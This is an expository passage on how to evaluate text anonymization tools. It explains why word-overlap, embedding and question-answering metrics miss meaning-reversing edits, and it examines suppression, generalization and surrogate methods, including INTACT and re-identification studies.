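Weighted precision measures lost information better than a plain count does, but a predictable word can still be important. In a radiology report, "no" is easy to predict before "evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). If BERT gave "no" a probability of 90%, its weight would be about 0.1, against 4.6 for a drug name with a probability of 1%. Needlessly masking the drug name would then count more than 40 times as much as masking the word that rules out a collapsed lung. A reader who sees a black bar in place of "no" might guess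 the word, but the score would be the same if the tool deleted it without leaving a mark, so that the report read "evidence of pneumothorax".

### Word overlap and the missing "not"

A tool that rewrites whole passages may not produce a list of masks to check, so researchers often compare its output with the source. Two common measures, BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarization, depend on how many words the two texts share.

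ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between the edited text and the source. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), a study of medical error correction, defines it as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the number of shared words divided by the length of the edited text, and recall is the same number divided by the length of the source. ROUGE-L replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. BLEU measures what share of the edited text's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs also occur in the source, with a penalty if the edited text is shorter than the source.

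Suppose a language model copies a 100-word note perfectly, except that it drops the word "not" from the sentence "The scan did not show a tumor".

- The edited note has 99 words, all of which are in the source, so precision is 99/99 = 1.
- The source has 100 words, of which 99 survive, so recall is 99/100 = 0.99.
- ROUGE-1 is 2 × 1 × 0.99 ÷ 1.99 = 0.995.

A perfect copy would score 1. ROUGE-L is also 0.995, because the 99 remaining words keep their order. BLEU is slightly lower, because deleting "not" creates new word sequences such as "did show". It is about 0.975 if the sentence is in the middle of the note and those sequences occur nowhere else in it. All three scores are nearly perfect, although the note now states the opposite of the radiologist's finding.

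The penalty shrinks as the document grows, though the missing "not" matters just as much to the patient in a longer note. For a note of *n* words that loses one, ROUGE-1 is 2(*n* − 1) ÷ (2*n* − 1), or 0.9995 when the note has 1,000 words.

Careful anonymization can score worse than the edit that reversed the finding. Suppose a second editor changes only five identifying words in the 100-word note, replacing each with an invented one.

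| Edit | Words shared with the source | ROUGE-1 | Scan finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | 99 | 0.995 | Reversed |
| Replace five identifying words | 95 | 0.950 | Unchanged |
| Replace five identifying words and delete "not" | 94 | 0.945 | Reversed |

Ranking the edits by ROUGE-1 would put one that reverses a finding at the top. The last two rows are a more realistic comparison, because an anonymizing tool has to change something. Their scores differ by only 0.005, so a researcher would have no reason to suspect that one of the notes was dangerous.

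Some developers also use overlap as a target. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) includes a prompt telling a model to keep BLEU and ROUGE similarity as high as possible. This probably discourages needless rewriting, which helps fidelity, but a model could drop a "not" and reverse a sentence's meaning while still following the instruction almost perfectly.

Researchers often add ratings from a language model acting as a judge. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) uses a judge to rate readability, preservation of meaning and invented content, and also reports ROUGE and BLEU. A judge that reads both notes may well detect the reversal, but averaging can hide its low rating. The utility score in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) is the mean of readability, meaning and ROUGE-L, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge gave our note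 1 for readability and 0 for meaning, the note would still score (1 + 0 + 0.995) ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

Ratings by AI models can also be unstable. Grötzner and Tippe compared a model's ratings with a human expert's on whether editing a prompt had caused the answer to lose critical information. Just reversing the order of the two answers raised agreement for prompts edited by Presidio from 0.66 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They dropped automated utility scores from the final study and had people rate utility instead.

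### Embedding similarity

Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings instead of words. A model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have vectors pointing in similar directions. Researchers calculate the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Changing "doctor" to "physician" should lower this score only slightly, even though it reduces word overlap.

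Negation is a known weakness of the method. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to the way embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" appear in almost the same contexts, so their vectors are close together.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models rated the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth rated them equally close. The negation's similarity scores were between 0.93 and 0.97. A larger test used sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. Even among pairs rated nearly equivalent, the models put a sentence closer to its negation than to its partner about 23% of the time.

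Longer texts can make this worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" for former Fulbright scholars. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

Embeddings can also miss the loss of rare words, such as names and technical terms. *I Am No One* (2026) therefore adds a measure that gives more weight to words found in few documents. This should help detect a missing drug name, but it is unlikely to help detect a missing "not", because that word appears in many documents.

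Evidence from radiology suggests that these weaknesses extend beyond contrived sentences. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrote chest scan reports to introduce either clinically serious or harmless changes. One serious change enlarged a mass from 3 centimeters to 8, while a harmless one moved a breathing tube from within 1 centimeter of a landmark to within 0.9. They tested BLEU, ROUGE-L, the embedding-based BERTScore and several medical measures, and found that existing measures often failed to distinguish serious errors from harmless ones and penalized harmless rewording too heavily. They studied reports that AI generates from scans, but an evaluator comparing an anonymized note with its source faces the same problem.

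Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. The same paper reanalyzes data in which six radiologists counted clinically serious errors in the same reports. The average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the type of error and the set of reports.

### Question-answering tests

Another approach is to answer the same questions using the source and then the edited record, and compare the answers. For the 100-word note, the answer to "Did the scan show a tumor?" would be "no" based on the source and "yes" based on the edited version. This comes closer to measuring fidelity as defined here, because it compares conclusions.

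*Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) applied the method to customer-service conversations. Two language models running on local computers replaced personal details with realistic false ones, and their results were compared with those of four other tools. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered questions about each conversation before and after editing. Some questions were about names, usernames and email addresses, while others were about whether anyone seemed dissatisfied and whether the conversation had finished.

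| Method | Personal details removed | Same answer, all questions | Same answer, questions that depend on a name or similar detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 56% | 61% | 52% |
| Google DLP | 65% | 52% | 36% |
| BERT-based deletion | 98% | 57% | 26% |
| BERT-based deletion and substitution | 98% | 82% | 75% |
| Substitution by GPT-oss | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Substitution by DeepSeek-r1 | 99% | 93% | 93% |

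The researchers also checked whether each text kept its emotional tone (positive, neutral or negative). Every method scored above 99%, including the deletion method that preserved only 26% of the answers about names and similar details. A utility score based on tone alone would have missed nearly all of this loss.

These tests only partly solve the problem. They covered 50 conversations. Before scoring, Albanese and colleagues used a table of substitutions to turn the invented names back into the real ones, so their figures measure what someone with the table can recover. A reader without it would confidently give the false name. The prompt also told the models to replace all numbers, including dates. A $40 refund promised for May 3 could become a $70 refund promised for June 9, and none of the listed types of question would reveal the change.

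A question-answering test can only find errors in what its questions cover, and averaging can hide serious errors here too. If one question in 20 concerns the tumor, a note with that finding reversed still scores 95%. It would be better to report results on the critical questions separately and, when people answer the questions, to record how confident they are in their wrong answers.

*Tau-Eval* (2025), a framework for testing anonymization tools, measures how anonymization affects performance on a task. A researcher trains a model to perform a task on the original texts, such as classifying them, and records how much its performance drops on the anonymized ones. This is a sensible test if the task matches the texts' purpose, but even if performance doesn't drop, the anonymized texts may not be safe to use for anything else.

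### What stronger privacy costs

Editors have good reason to worry about changing too little. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested anonymization on 53 interview transcripts, chosen because AI agents had already identified the speakers. After Presidio masked names and similar details, agents still identified 26 to 40 of the speakers, depending on the model. The researchers' own system, which also rewrote revealing context, reduced this to between 0 and 7, but kept only 72% to 76% of the information measured by their utility test.

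Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, studied the same tension with MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams that include patient descriptions. They estimated how much of a description someone who already knew three facts about the patient could recover from the edited data. The estimate was 74% after Microsoft's Azure tool had removed personal details, compared with 85% for the unedited text and 20% for someone who had only the three facts.

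The 74% covers every statement in the description, including symptoms and test results. A tool that hid the patient's name but kept the medical content for researchers would therefore score badly if anyone could still work out which record was the patient's. This measure creates part of the conflict between privacy and utility. It is still defensible, because a patient whose neighbor had found their record would most want the medical content hidden.

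To measure utility, Xin and colleagues had a language model answer the exam questions. It got 69% right with the original descriptions, 67% after the Azure edits and 44% with no description at all. They also trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write new descriptions under differential privacy, the formal guarantee that no individual's data affects the output much. Even at the loosest setting they tested, the share of information someone could recover fell to about 10%, but accuracy fell to 42%, slightly below the score with no description. At the strictest setting, GPT-2 wrote in one description that an examination had found no abnormalities, then described widespread tenderness and a growth. A newer model might write more coherent records, so these results don't establish how much utility must be lost under differential privacy.

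Xin and colleagues also found that measuring word overlap overstates privacy. After GPT-4o removed personal details and paraphrased the descriptions, 66% of the information counted as protected under a ROUGE-based score, but 33% did under a score based on meaning, because the same facts were still there in different words. ROUGE can therefore overstate either fidelity or privacy, depending on the study.

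Better instructions can improve privacy with less loss of fidelity. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) started with a one-sentence prompt and had a language model propose revisions, keeping those that improved privacy or utility on a small set of examples. They did this for five collections of text, including European court cases. On the court cases, the share of sensitive details that Qwen3-30B masked rose from 36% to 92%, while similarity to the source rose slightly, from 54% to 56%. Similarity is a weak measure of fidelity, since a text that has lost a "not" can score high while saying the opposite of the source, but the result suggests that many tools could protect people better without removing more of what readers need.

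On MedQA, the search produced a prompt with instructions for Qwen to keep every fact essential to the diagnosis, including findings that point to one particular disease. Qwen also had to generalize age, gender, ethnicity and location, change the writing style aggressively, and finally check whether a trained physician could still reach the diagnosis.

Qwen did not fully preserve the findings when instructed to. The share of exam questions answered correctly from its edited descriptions was 45.9%, down from 58.6% with the original one-sentence prompt. The share fell only slightly for Mistral, from 54.9% to 53.2%, and rose for Gemma, from 46.8% to 56.8%. An instruction to preserve the findings is therefore worth giving, but giving it does not show that the model followed it.

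The privacy score that Loiseau and colleagues used for MedQA may explain part of the loss. It measured how far the writing style had moved from the source, so rewording raised the score whether or not it made the patient harder to identify. More rewording also creates more chances to drop a word such as "not". Age and gender can also matter to a diagnosis, so generalizing them may remove some of the medical evidence.

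Grötzner and Tippe argue that in some technical tasks, no way of editing the text can provide both strong privacy and high utility. They call this the "semantic coupling limit". They tested a system that rewrites a user's prompt before it goes to an outside language model. In one of the 127 test prompts, a user couldn't activate a program called PhotoMaster Pro X and quoted an error code. The system changed the program's name to "ImageEditor Ultimate" but kept the code. Since the code belonged to PhotoMaster, the outside model gave irrelevant advice.

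This example shows how one invented detail can make a true one misleading, but it is weak evidence that the limit is unavoidable. Many people may use the same program, so its name alone would not normally identify anyone, and the system could have hidden only the license key. The claim also rests on only 25 prompts with many personal details. Human raters found severe loss of utility in 28% of cases for the rewriting system and 16% for Presidio, a difference of three prompts.

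Another of their cases supports the limit better. A user wanted career advice that depended on a specific published paper, and the system left the paper's name in. Naming the paper could reveal who the user was, but hiding it would have removed the subject of the request, so rewording could not have solved the problem.

### When "anonymized" is a false claim

Hospitals and companies often tell people that they share only anonymized records. Patients have no practical way to check this claim and may agree to the sharing because of it. If someone could still reasonably identify them from the records, the claim is false and misleads them, even if the edited text is faithful to its source.

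Pilán and colleagues call removing HIPAA's 18 kinds of identifier de-identification rather than anonymization, because a record can contain many other clues to who someone is. A hospital that removes all 18 can truthfully say it followed the checklist, but this doesn't show that the records are anonymous. High recall doesn't show this either, since a tool that catches 99% of 10,000 names leaves 100 readable.

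A poor benchmark result does not prove that a particular file is identifiable. The 53 interviews were unusually revealing, and the same file can be anonymous to one recipient but not to another. But the organization that promises anonymity needs evidence for it. If it has only run a tool that masks names and dates, it could tell patients, "We removed your name, address and date of birth, but someone who knows you might still recognize your record."

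## Removing details or making them vaguer

Removing details from a record (suppression) or making them vaguer (generalization) adds nothing invented. In this respect, both are safer than substituting false names and ages, since neither will make readers believe in a hospital visit that never happened. But both can change how the remaining words fit together, and readers draw conclusions from that too.

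### Losing track of who did what

Many tools put the same label in place of every name. Consider an invented ward record:

> Dr Osei prescribed 5 mg. Dr Brandt raised the dose to 50 mg. Dr Osei warned the family.

After masking, it reads:

> Dr [NAME] prescribed 5 mg. Dr [NAME] raised the dose to 50 mg. Dr [NAME] warned the family.

In the source, Brandt made the tenfold change, and the doctor who had chosen the lower dose raised the alarm. A reader of the redacted version could easily think one doctor made the change and then admitted it.

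*Towards De-identification of Legal Texts* (Garat and Wonsever, 2019) gives an example from a Uruguayan court. A man accused of abuse by one woman admitted only to buying a phone chip from another. If both women's names are replaced with "X", a reader may conclude that the complainant sold him the chip, which could affect how much the reader trusts her.

The usual remedy is a separate label for each person, such as AA and BB in the Uruguayan judgments. The editor then has to work out which names refer to the same person. One of those judgments calls the same man "Pérez Rodríguez, Pedro", "Pedro Pérez" and "Pedro", and also mentions his brother, Juan Pérez. Mistakes can be worse than using one label for everybody, because a wrong label attributes one person's acts to another. Garat and Wonsever report that many of about 17,000 hand-edited judgments contain leftover names or labels assigned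 to the wrong people.

People can consistently link different names for the same thing when they set out to. Pilán and colleagues had the annotators of their court benchmark link names such as "Turkish Government" and "Government of the Republic of Turkey". Agreement between annotators was 0.944, where 1 is perfect.

*Closing the Gap* (2020), a study of software that finds medical concepts in notes, replaces every detail of the same type with the same placeholder to make the text more uniform for the software. That is reasonable if the software only has to find the concepts. By contrast, *Annotation of Trauma-related Linguistic Features in Psychiatric Electronic Health Records* describes giving each person in 101 psychiatric notes a distinct label, which matters in notes about trauma because a reader has to know who hurt whom.

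Language models that read edited text also do better with distinct labels. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of hiding details from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, in medical questions, reasoning problems and questions about supplied documents. Methods that kept people and places distinct clearly outperformed a uniform "[REDACTED]". Some of this advantage may come from the scoring, because the researchers turned labels in the model's answers back into the original names, which is impossible with "[REDACTED]". Telling the model that the text was anonymized and that some context might be missing didn't help, perhaps because that doesn't reveal which blanks refer to the same person.

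### Losing a qualifier

Identifying details often appear in phrases that qualify a claim. Suppose a social worker writes, "According to her former husband, Martin Hale, she drank heavily." A tool can mask the name without changing the sentence's meaning, but if it deletes the whole opening phrase, only "She drank heavily" remains, and the former husband's allegation reads as the social worker's own finding.

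Dates can cause the same trouble. "He had no seizures until March 2019" contains a month, which the HIPAA checklist does not allow. If the tool deletes "until March 2019", the edited note reads "He had no seizures", and the negation now covers the man's whole life. If the tool instead masks the negation itself, such as "never" or "not", it reverses the statement.

Older software also removed qualifiers that had nothing to do with anyone's identity. *Development and evaluation of an open source software tool for deidentification* (2006) describes a program for pathology reports that wrongly removed an average of 2.6 phrases per report, mainly because its long lists of names and places contained ordinary words. It deleted "black", "orange" and "L4-5" (a position in the lower spine). The pathologists who reviewed the reports still found them easy to understand, but a readable report on spinal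 surgery may no longer specify which part of the spine the surgeon operated on.

### Losing the reason for a decision

Removing the reason for a decision can make the decision look careless or harsh. Take the sentence "The surgeon postponed the operation because the patient, a Jehovah's Witness, would not accept a transfusion." The patient's religion is a quasi-identifier, and the refusal strongly suggests it, so a cautious editor might delete everything after "operation". An auditor looking into delays would probably blame the hospital. The editor could instead write "because the patient declined part of the treatment", which hides the religion but still explains the delay.

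*A de-identified database of 11,979 verbal autopsy open-ended responses*, a collection of interviews about deaths, removes only the year from dates. The original plan was to remove dates entirely, but it was changed so that researchers could measure the time between events. In one interview, a man described his wife's bleeding and said that she reached the hospital at 8 p.m. and received no care until 8 a.m. The database replaces the hospital's name with "[HOSPITAL]" but keeps both times, so the reader can see that the delay he blamed for her death lasted twelve hours.

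How often automatic masking removes important information depends on the records. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) tested a name-masking model on 5,042 British reports of suspected side effects. The model left 97% of the reports untouched, but in 156 it masked at least one word that wasn't a name. An expert read those 156 reports with the masks in place and suspected that 22% were missing clinically relevant information. After seeing the hidden words, he put the figure at 20%, or about one in 160 of all the reports.

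Those percentages are close, but the expert did not always suspect the right reports. In one published example he missed that the hidden words were relevant, and in another he suspected a loss that turned out not to matter. Even an expert can't reliably tell from a gap whether the missing words were important.

### Deleting without a visible gap

If a deletion leaves no mark, the reader has no reason to ask what is missing. Suppose a nurse writes:

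> Her husband stayed in the room and answered most of the questions. She said she felt safe at home.

A tool instructed to remove references to relatives might delete the first sentence without marking the gap. The remaining sentence is accurate, but a reader will take it as good evidence that the woman is safe. In the source it is weak evidence, because she may not have felt able to speak freely. A mark such as "[sentence about a relative removed]" would not restore the missing fact, but it would give a doctor a reason to check.

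Visible gaps also let readers notice inconsistent editing. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) reported that one presentation appeared six times, with different parts blocked out, in the files on Jeffrey Epstein that the US Justice Department released.

One argument for hiding the edits is that obvious marks show that a document is sensitive and may attract people who want to identify someone in it, as Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks*. This argument is reasonable for some public releases but less persuasive for a note that one hospital sends to another, because the recipient already knows that the note is sensitive and may rely on it to treat a patient.

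### How INTACT chooses a broader term

Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues developed INTACT, a system that replaces details with broader terms and, where possible, avoids leaving gaps or adding false details. It starts with a document in which someone has already marked the sensitive details and labeled each by type, such as person, place or organization.

1. **Handle the simple cases by rule.** Each person or reference number gets a numbered label, such as "PERSON 1". A full date becomes a month and year, or something broader.
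2. **Generate candidates.** For any other detail, a language model reads the sentence and writes five broader replacements, ordered from most specific to most general. For "Catholic", the list begins with "Christian" and ends with "Believer in a particular faith".
3. **Try to guess the original.** The model reads the whole edited document with one candidate in place and makes five guesses at the hidden detail. A guess succeeds if it shares a significant word with the original. For names, it is enough to share four consecutive letters, so "Turkish" counts as a successful guess at "Turkey".
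4. **Select a replacement.** The system uses the most specific candidate for which every guess failed. If the model can see through all five, the system falls back on a label such as "ORG 2".

In the researchers' example, the model could not recover "Catholic" from "Monotheist", so the system accepted "Monotheist" as the replacement. It then uses the same replacement wherever the detail recurs in the document.

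The researchers used Mistral 7B, a small model that runs on a local computer, so the unedited documents never had to leave it. They tested INTACT on details that annotators had already marked in the Text Anonymization Benchmark's court cases, so the results measure how it replaces sensitive details, not how well it finds them. INTACT chose the most specific candidate for 53% of details and fell back on a label for about 22%. For organizations it used a label almost half the time, probably because court documents contain so many clues to the organization's identity.

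### What the tests of INTACT found

The researchers compared INTACT with deletion, type labels, realistic substitutes that GPT-3.5 generated for Presidio, and a language model that Yao Dou and colleagues had trained to write more abstract phrases. They also tested a version of INTACT that skipped the guessing test and always used the most specific candidate.

They measured utility in two ways. "Content kept" measures the embedding similarity between each detail and its replacement, giving more weight to details that are hard to predict. For "grouping kept", software sorts the original and edited documents into four groups by subject, and the score shows how closely the two groupings match. To measure privacy, they trained another model on other parts of the court's judgments and had it match each edited document to a person. The table gives the results for the benchmark's 127 test cases.

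| Method | Content kept | Grouping kept | People correctly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 77.7% | 30.2% | 11.0% |
| Type labels | 84.8% | 64.2% | 13.4% |
| Presidio with invented substitutes | 85.8% | 66.0% | 11.8% |
| Dou and colleagues' model | 88.4% | 58.7% | 15.0% |
| INTACT | 88.5% | 80.0% | 12.6% |
| INTACT, always the most specific candidate | 91.3% | 89.9% | 14.2% |

INTACT preserved the grouping much better than deletion did, while the attacking model matched only slightly more people, 16 instead of 14. A second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results, with 17 people matched. These differences are too small to rank the methods by privacy with any confidence, but they suggest that using broader terms need not expose many more people than deletion does.

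The researchers also had a person rate the truthfulness of 600 replacements for details other than names and reference numbers. The rater judged 93.2% of INTACT's replacements truthful, compared with 95.2% of those from Dou and colleagues' model and 19.7% of Presidio's. Dou and colleagues' model more often produced a truthful phrase that was no vaguer than the original, which does little for privacy. INTACT sometimes did this too, for example by replacing "unemployed" with "jobless".

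About four in five of Presidio's substitutes were untrue, yet they kept 85.8% of the content by the embedding measure, so the measure is nearly useless for detecting false statements. INTACT did far better, with 93.2% of its replacements truthful, but at that rate a document with 30 such replacements would contain about two untruthful ones.

### When a broader term makes a sentence false

Whether making a detail vaguer keeps a sentence true depends on the words around that detail. Developers often assume that it always does. In one of Xin and colleagues' sanitizing prompts, the instruction to keep the original meaning continues, "do not invent new information instead generalize information".

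If "She has Parkinson's disease" is true, "She has a neurological disease" must also be true, because Parkinson's is a neurological disease. But "She did not have Parkinson's disease" can be true when "She did not have a neurological disease" is false, for example if she had epilepsy. The generalized version of the clinic letter replaced the first of these negative statements with the second, so its reader would believe that the doctor had ruled out far more than she had.

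Linguists call a position in a sentence upward entailing if replacing the term there with a broader one keeps the sentence true, and downward entailing if replacing it with a narrower one does. Negation reverses the direction. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) gives the example that "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) lists other words with this effect, including "no", "never", "few" and "at most".

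The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* explains that "all" is downward entailing for the noun that follows it and upward entailing for the rest of the sentence. This means a true sentence with "all" stays true if that noun is replaced with a narrower term, or if the rest of the sentence is made broader. With "exactly three", using either a broader or a narrower term can make a true sentence false.

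| Source | Broader version | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| She has Parkinson's disease. | She has a neurological disease. | Yes |
| She did not have Parkinson's disease. | She did not have a neurological disease. | No, she may have epilepsy. |
| All the patients live in Leeds. | All the patients live in England. | Yes |
| All patients with Parkinson's disease improved. | All patients with a neurological disease improved. | No, patients with epilepsy may not have improved. |
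| Exactly three patients had Parkinson's disease. | Exactly three patients had a neurological disease. | No, a fourth may have had epilepsy. |
| If she has Parkinson's disease, stop the drug. | If she has a neurological disease, stop the drug. | No, the drug may be safe for people with epilepsy. |

Replacing the disease in "She did not have Parkinson's disease" with a narrower term would keep the sentence true but would not protect privacy, since "She did not have early-onset Parkinson's disease" still names the disease. A better edit is "The doctor ruled out one particular neurological disease". A visible label, as in "She did not have [DISEASE]", also works and can be more faithful than a fluent phrase, even if it is clumsy.

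### Whether INTACT avoids the problem

INTACT does not appear to address this problem. It defines a truthful replacement as one that covers the meaning of the original detail, and "a neurological disease" covers "Parkinson's disease". The model receives the sentence when it generates candidates, so it might account for a "not", but its instructions mention only broader terms and grammatical fit. The guessing test checks whether someone could recover the hidden detail, not whether the new sentence is true.

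Reusing replacements adds to the risk. If a letter first says "She feared that she had Parkinson's disease" and later says that she did not have it, the system chooses a replacement for the first sentence and copies it into the second without rechecking it.

Even the rule for dates can fail. The researchers write that such rules ensure truthful replacements, and this holds for "He appeared in court on 3 August 2003", which entails that he appeared in August 2003. But "He did not appear in court on 3 August 2003" does not entail that he did not appear in August 2003, because he might have appeared the next day.

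The truthfulness ratings don't show how often this happens. The rater saw 70 characters of text on either side of each detail, which would often include a nearby "not", but judged only whether the replacement kept the detail's content. The paper does not report separate results for negated sentences or sentences with "all". The 93.2% figure is good evidence that small models can find suitable broader terms, but not that 93.2% of the edited sentences were true.

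A second model could catch many of these errors by checking whether each edited sentence follows from its source. Small local models keep the source private, but they vary in how well they handle negation. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, asked seven of them to judge whether a claim was true, false or undetermined, given a simple statement such as "John did not visit PlaceA". Three models scored above 85% on all three tests. The other four scored below 60% when the statement and the claim described different events, where the right answer was "undetermined". The test sentences named specific people and places and did not include "all" or a switch to a broader term, so a developer would have to test those cases separately.

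A test of fidelity also has to compare the edited text with the *unedited* source. *Tau-Eval* includes tests of whether anonymization disrupts entailment, in which the tool edits both the statement and the conclusion. If it changes "Parkinson's disease" to "a neurological disease" in both, the conclusion may still follow from the statement although neither matches the source. Even a comparison with the source would miss the silent deletion of the husband's presence, because "She said she felt safe at home" does follow from the nurse's note. Catching that would require a second check for important facts in the source that are missing from the edited record.

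### Softened wording

A broader term can be true and still give the wrong idea of how serious something was, or hide who was to blame. Suppose an AI system replaces "The porter assaulted a patient" with "There was an incident involving a porter and a patient". The new sentence is still true, because every assault is an incident. But readers usually expect a writer who knows of an assault to call it one, so they will probably imagine an argument or an accident. The new sentence would also be true if the patient had attacked the porter.

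An edit can hide who was responsible for an act without hiding how serious it was, or the reverse. "A patient was assaulted" leaves out the attacker, and "The porter behaved inappropriately toward a patient" makes the assault sound minor. If the editor has to hide the porter's job, "A member of staff assaulted a patient" keeps both the severity and the fact that staff were responsible.

Sylwia Frankowska-Takhari, an accessibility specialist at Springer Nature, described a similar softening in an AI summary in a 2026 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. She pasted excerpts from two studies of disabled academics into Microsoft Copilot and asked for the main themes. One person had reported being "kicked out" of a doctoral program after a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Copilot summarized this as "identity disruption and emotional strain". It summarized another person's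 complaint of being left without any support system as "administrative barriers".

Frankowska-Takhari writes that nothing in the summary was factually incorrect. That seems generous, since the university's decision to remove a student is different from the student's emotional strain. But a summary of themes has to leave out most of what each person said, and an informal exercise with one system can't show how often models soften testimony when told to hide someone's identity and keep everything else. An anonymizing editor could protect the student by writing "The university removed me from a degree program after a psychiatric diagnosis", which omits the name of the illness and the level of the degree but still says what the university did.

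## Replacing details with invented ones

A surrogate is an invented but realistic detail that replaces a real one, and it can avoid some of the damage that gaps and vague phrases cause. If "Dr Brandt" becomes "Dr Keller" throughout the ward record, readers can still see that one doctor prescribed the drug and another raised the dose. But readers who take the new name for a real one will believe something the source does not support, and the protection often depends on readers being unable to tell which details are invented.

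### Hiding in plain sight

The main argument for surrogates in medicine is that software always misses some identifiers, and surrogates make those harder to spot. KP Researcher Profiles' *Scalable and Robust Clinical Text De-Identification Tools*, a summary of a research grant, gives the example of a man who comes for a heart evaluation with his son Doug. If a tool replaces the father's name and age with symbols but misses the son's name, "Doug" stands out as real. If the tool writes "Mr. Jones, a 64 yo male with his son Doug" instead, readers can't tell that Jones and 64 are invented but Doug is real. The developers call this "hiding in plain sight".

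Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013), in *Hiding in plain sight*, tested whether surrogates, the invented details that replace real ones, could hide identifiers that software had missed. They used 81 medical notes, 31 from oncology and 50 from family practice. A health informatics specialist and two people trained to extract data from medical charts read the edited notes. The results suggested that surrogates could conceal about 90% of the missed identifiers. If a tool finds 95 of every 100 identifiers and readers recognize only a tenth of the five it misses, the effective rate of protection rises from 95% to 99.5%.

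Later tests found weaker protection. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which surrogates kept human readers from spotting about 70% of leaked identifiers, but warns that an attacker using machine learning could expose about two-thirds of the leaks. In a "parrot attack", the attacker labels everything that looks like an identifier in some of the released notes, trains a new tool on those labels and runs it on other notes. The new tool tends to miss the same kinds of detail as the tool that anonymized the notes, so the names it overlooks are probably real.

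Surrogates can also protect messages to chatbots. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that in a trial of 100 queries, a Claude model instructed to recover the original details from edited messages recovered none. That is a fairly easy test, since nothing about the name "Jones" reveals which name it replaced. The rest of the text may still identify the person. Osborne and colleagues describe an experiment by Patsakis and Lykousas with short descriptions of 20 celebrities. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, identified 73% of the unedited descriptions and none of those with surrogates, but with a better prompt it identified 69% of those with surrogates. Celebrities are much easier to recognize than patients, so the rate would presumably be lower for medical notes.

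*Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* recommends surrogates partly because they give whoever holds the data "plausible deniability for any specific record". If a real patient's name turns up in a released note, the hospital can say the name may be invented. An honest reader can't tell which details are real either, and so can't rely on any particular name, age or date.

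A general warning that details are invented can leave the protection intact. Osborne and colleagues' tool adds a header to each file stating that synthetic text has replaced the personal information, mainly to avoid legal trouble if an invented identity matches a real person. Readers then know not to trust the names but still can't pick out a real one. More specific marking might remove that protection.

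### How invented identities can mislead

*The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a system that replaces names, places and addresses in clinical notes. When the paper was written, the system's replacement names matched the gender of the originals but not their ethnicity, and it chose addresses at random. These replacements don't affect a study of drug doses, but a researcher who estimated patients' ethnicity from their surnames, or their exposure to pollution from their addresses, would get meaningless results.

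Invented details can also match a real person. *Use of “Hidden in Plain Sight” de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data* (Farrow, Wilde and colleagues, 2022) compared surrogates generated for 169,964 Scottish patients with real people in the same region and found 94 possible matches, or 0.06%. Of these, 85 had the same gender, date of birth and postcode as a real person, and only eight shared a full name along with a date of birth or postcode. The paper describes this rate as acceptably low, and it probably is for research under controlled access. But someone who mistook such a record for a neighbor's would attribute another person's illness to that neighbor.

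Using the same false name for a person throughout a document can expose a real name that the tool missed. If a note mentions a patient called Sandy six times and the tool changes only five of the mentions to "Sara", the odd name out is likely to be the real one. Osborne and colleagues therefore tested a method that, at each mention, has equal odds of repeating the last false name or picking a new one. In their example, six mentions of Sandy become Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria and Maria, so a leftover "Sandy" would not stand out.

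A document counted as leaking if a missed identifier appeared in it more times than the most frequent surrogate. When software missed one identifier in a thousand, the new method reduced the share of leaking documents from 27.1% to 0.1%. These figures come from simulated errors and this counting rule, not from people trying to find the real names.

If one patient is called Sara when she reports chest pain, Ann when she has a normal scan and Maria when she goes home with a new prescription, a reader will think the note describes three women. Osborne and colleagues measured the effect of changing names on a language model, not on human readers. The model, which was trained for the task, could still judge whether a finding concerned the patient or someone else, scoring 0.927 with changing names and 0.918 with consistent ones.

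An older program that looked for genetic markers was less reliable, with results that differed for five of 144 notes. In one emergency department note, it found no markers in the original but one or two in the versions with surrogates, apparently because it mistook "ER" (emergency room) for estrogen receptor. Replacing details that had no medical meaning had changed how the program interpreted the words around them.

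The edits can also change details that don't identify anyone. Albanese and colleagues used a prompt to replace all numbers, and one of its examples changes "1st" to "2nd". In a clinic letter, the same instruction could turn a patient's first stroke into her second. The prompt also tells the model to return only the edited text, so the output contains no warning of the change.

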